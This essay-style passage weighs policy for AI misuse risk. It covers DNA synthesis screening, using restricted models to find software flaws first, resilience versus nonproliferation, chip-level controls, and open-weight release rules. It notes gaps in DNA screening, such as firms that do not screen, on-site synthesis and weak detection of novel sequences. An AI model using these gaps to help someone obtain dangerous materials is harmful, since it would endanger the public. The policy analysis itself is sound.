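Someone who has worked out how to make a biological weapon still has to obtain the materials. Laboratories often order synthetic DNA from companies that make it to order. These companies can check whether the requested DNA resembles the genetic material of a dangerous organism and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. The check works the same way whether the customer got the information from an unrestricted model, a restricted one or a library.

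Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a trade group founded in 2009, agree to screen their orders and customers. By a common estimate, they account for about 80% of the market. Few countries require screening by law. In 2024 the American government set out rules that would make researchers with federal funding buy only from companies that screen, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace them.

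Companies outside the group may check less carefully or not at all, and some laboratories can make DNA on site. Screening software also relies heavily on what scientists already know to be dangerous, so it is likely to work less well against something new. This gap matters if a model can reach results that nobody has published. Screening also does not stop attacks that need no DNA, such as cyberattacks.

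DNA screening can therefore have a weakest link too. If companies with 80% of the market screen their orders, they will stop many people who don't know about the checks, but a determined buyer may find a company that doesn't screen. This gap is easier to close than the one left by an open-weight model. A DNA company has premises, limited capacity and records of what it has shipped, and if a government makes it start screening, its later customers face the check. Nobody can add such a check to copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

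In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan recommend better screening, closer tracking of dangerous materials, and tests in which trusted experts look for gaps in the controls. Screening doesn't require everyone to give their research plans to a central authority. Nielsen's example of surveillance with built-in protection for the people being watched is encryption that could let a company check an order without revealing its contents.

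### Using stronger models for defence

If restricted models stay several months ahead, defenders with access to them should be able to find weaknesses before attackers with unrestricted models can. Bernardi and colleagues recommend that governments encourage this use of the lead. Toner thinks it can work to some extent in some cases, but not well enough to be the whole strategy.

Software is the best case for an incomplete restriction, because a developer can search its own code before the public has a comparable model. Using the restricted model, Mozilla found 271 flaws in Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version using Claude Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which handles a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 flaws in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of the model's most serious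 findings in open-source software. About 91% were real flaws, though only 62% were as serious as the model had estimated.

Schneier (2026), a well-known security expert, is more sceptical. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he disputes that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and objects that Anthropic has not released the details needed to check its claims. The tests by AISI and CAISI support Anthropic on developing exploits, which is a different skill from finding flaws. But his complaint that few flaws had been repaired was fair in June, and VulnCheck's figures strengthen it.

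Finding most of the flaws may not be enough. Suppose a program has ten flaws that a weaker, unrestricted model could find. If defenders have a 90% chance of finding each flaw and repair 60% of those they find, they have about a 0.2% chance of removing all ten before the weaker model appears. If both rates are 99%, the chance is about 82%. Stronger models help much more with finding flaws than with repairing them. A published repair can also show attackers where the flaw was, which puts people who are slow to update at greater risk.

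Defenders can make any single flaw less useful to an attacker, so they don't have to remove every one. Anthropic recommends securing default settings, requiring more than a password to log in, and keeping thorough records of activity. An attacker who gets past one protection then has to get past others, and may be noticed.

Security has also recovered from similar shocks before. Kapoor and Narayanan note that automated tools have long been able to find flaws at a scale no person could match, and were free to everyone. Defenders benefited more than attackers because they knew their own systems better and could examine them more closely. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that such changes can be painful, recalling that for a while in the internet's early years, 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites and search engines.

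Biology gives defenders fewer of these advantages. A strong model might suggest a treatment quickly, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and deliver it to everyone at risk, while an attacker might need to succeed only once. Nielsen says that starting a fire is much easier than defending against one. He expects AI to speed up the discovery of threats, but many defences need coordination across a whole society and move "at the speed of institutional change".

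Fire is also a hopeful comparison, because societies have learned to protect their buildings from it. According to a study Nielsen cites, the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety by 2014, or over $900 per person. He also mentions a half-serious calculation that a high-security biology laboratory costs only a few times as much per square foot as ordinary property in San Francisco, so a frightened enough society might be able to protect its buildings against disease. But such changes would take much longer than seven months. Some attacks might also be so cheap and destructive that no affordable defence would be adequate, and he worries about these most.

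### Restriction or resilience

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should make resilience, the capacity to limit and recover from harm, their main policy. They recommend early warning systems, defences against known threats, protection for whistleblowers and help for defenders who adopt AI. They reject nonproliferation policies, which limit how many people can obtain powerful AI, because these rely on barriers that can fail suddenly. If companies all depend on a few permitted models, a flaw in one could also affect many products at once.

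A 2026 essay estimates that nonproliferation can delay wide access to dangerous abilities by a few months at most. It accepts that limits on access may help in the short run and calls Project Glasswing important but insufficient. Its disagreement with Toner is smaller than it looks, since she also wants short delays and investment in defence.

The essay also acknowledges that American governments have struggled to organise work across many agencies and companies, which is a serious difficulty for its proposal because resilience requires such work. If so, defences will take longer to build, and a delay of a few months is more valuable. It also notes that an attacker can use a new AI ability without going through the slow process of adopting technology in an organisation. A hospital usually has to go through that process before it can use the ability to defend itself. To make its case, the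 essay would need to show that governments can build defences quickly enough, and that the physical steps in an attack will stay difficult as models get better at guiding people through them.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes another part of their view, that advanced AI will spread slowly through society. Faster adoption would help defenders if AI could also speed up repairs and vaccine production, but it would leave them less time to deal with each threat if AI mainly produced new ones.

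Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restrictions may backfire because people who can't get capable models legally turn to informal channels, foreign suppliers and smuggled chips, where their activity is harder to see. As evidence he cites a prosecution over at least $160 million worth of smuggled Nvidia chips and a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited public AI tools.

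This evidence shows that people get around restrictions, but not that the restrictions increased the danger. An employee who uses a banned chatbot to write a report is different from someone who wants to make a weapon. People who use a model with published weights can also go unmonitored, since they can run it on their own machines. Gomes would need to show that dangerous users do more harm through unmonitored channels than they would have done with easier access, or that monitoring had previously been stopping them.

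Gomes proposes letting models spread but building controls into the chips that run them. He suggests running the most capable models only on approved hardware, in addition to the training records and regular checks in earlier proposals. Chips without these controls would remain in use for years, but he answers that governance "need not achieve universal coverage to be effective" and compares it to door locks, which deter some burglars without stopping all of them. That is a good defence of incomplete controls on chips, but it applies equally to incomplete restrictions on models. His argument is stronger as a case for combining a restriction with legal access to affordable, monitored models. He thinks such access would keep more use where someone can audit it.

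The blogger Scott Alexander is more willing to wait. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he estimates that closed models are about six months ahead of open ones, which gives their developers time to warn others. He expects governments to do little until a small disaster happens and then to react forcefully. He argues that AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before making it a thousand times more effective, and that an attack at the earlier stage would alarm governments while the death toll was still low.

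Alexander acknowledges that attacks might be too rare to provide the warning. If there were one serious attempt every two years on average, and models took a year to go from slightly helpful to extremely dangerous, the chance of any attempt during that year would be only 39%. He expects AI to make attempts more frequent, and he thinks hacking will probably alarm governments first. But a ban on publishing weights after the first disaster would not remove the copies people had already downloaded. His approach is safe only if those models are still far from able to help cause a much larger disaster.

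Nielsen's doubts are the hardest to test. To show that defence can't keep pace, he would have to point to an attack that is cheap, easy to carry out and impossible to defend against at a reasonable cost, and nobody should publish such an example. Past successes in defence don't refute him, because he is worried about discoveries that haven't happened yet. People who trust in resilience can support their view more easily, by showing that for each ability restricted models already have, the defences will be in place before an unrestricted model has it too.

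A developer could make a model's release depend on how well society can withstand its misuse. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) includes society's resilience among four factors for deciding how large a safety margin an open-weight model needs. Under such a rule, a developer might wait until the most important software had been repaired before publishing a model that is good at finding software flaws, and hold back a model that could help spread a disease for which no vaccine existed. A competitor that didn't follow the rule could still publish first, so defenders could not count on having enough time.
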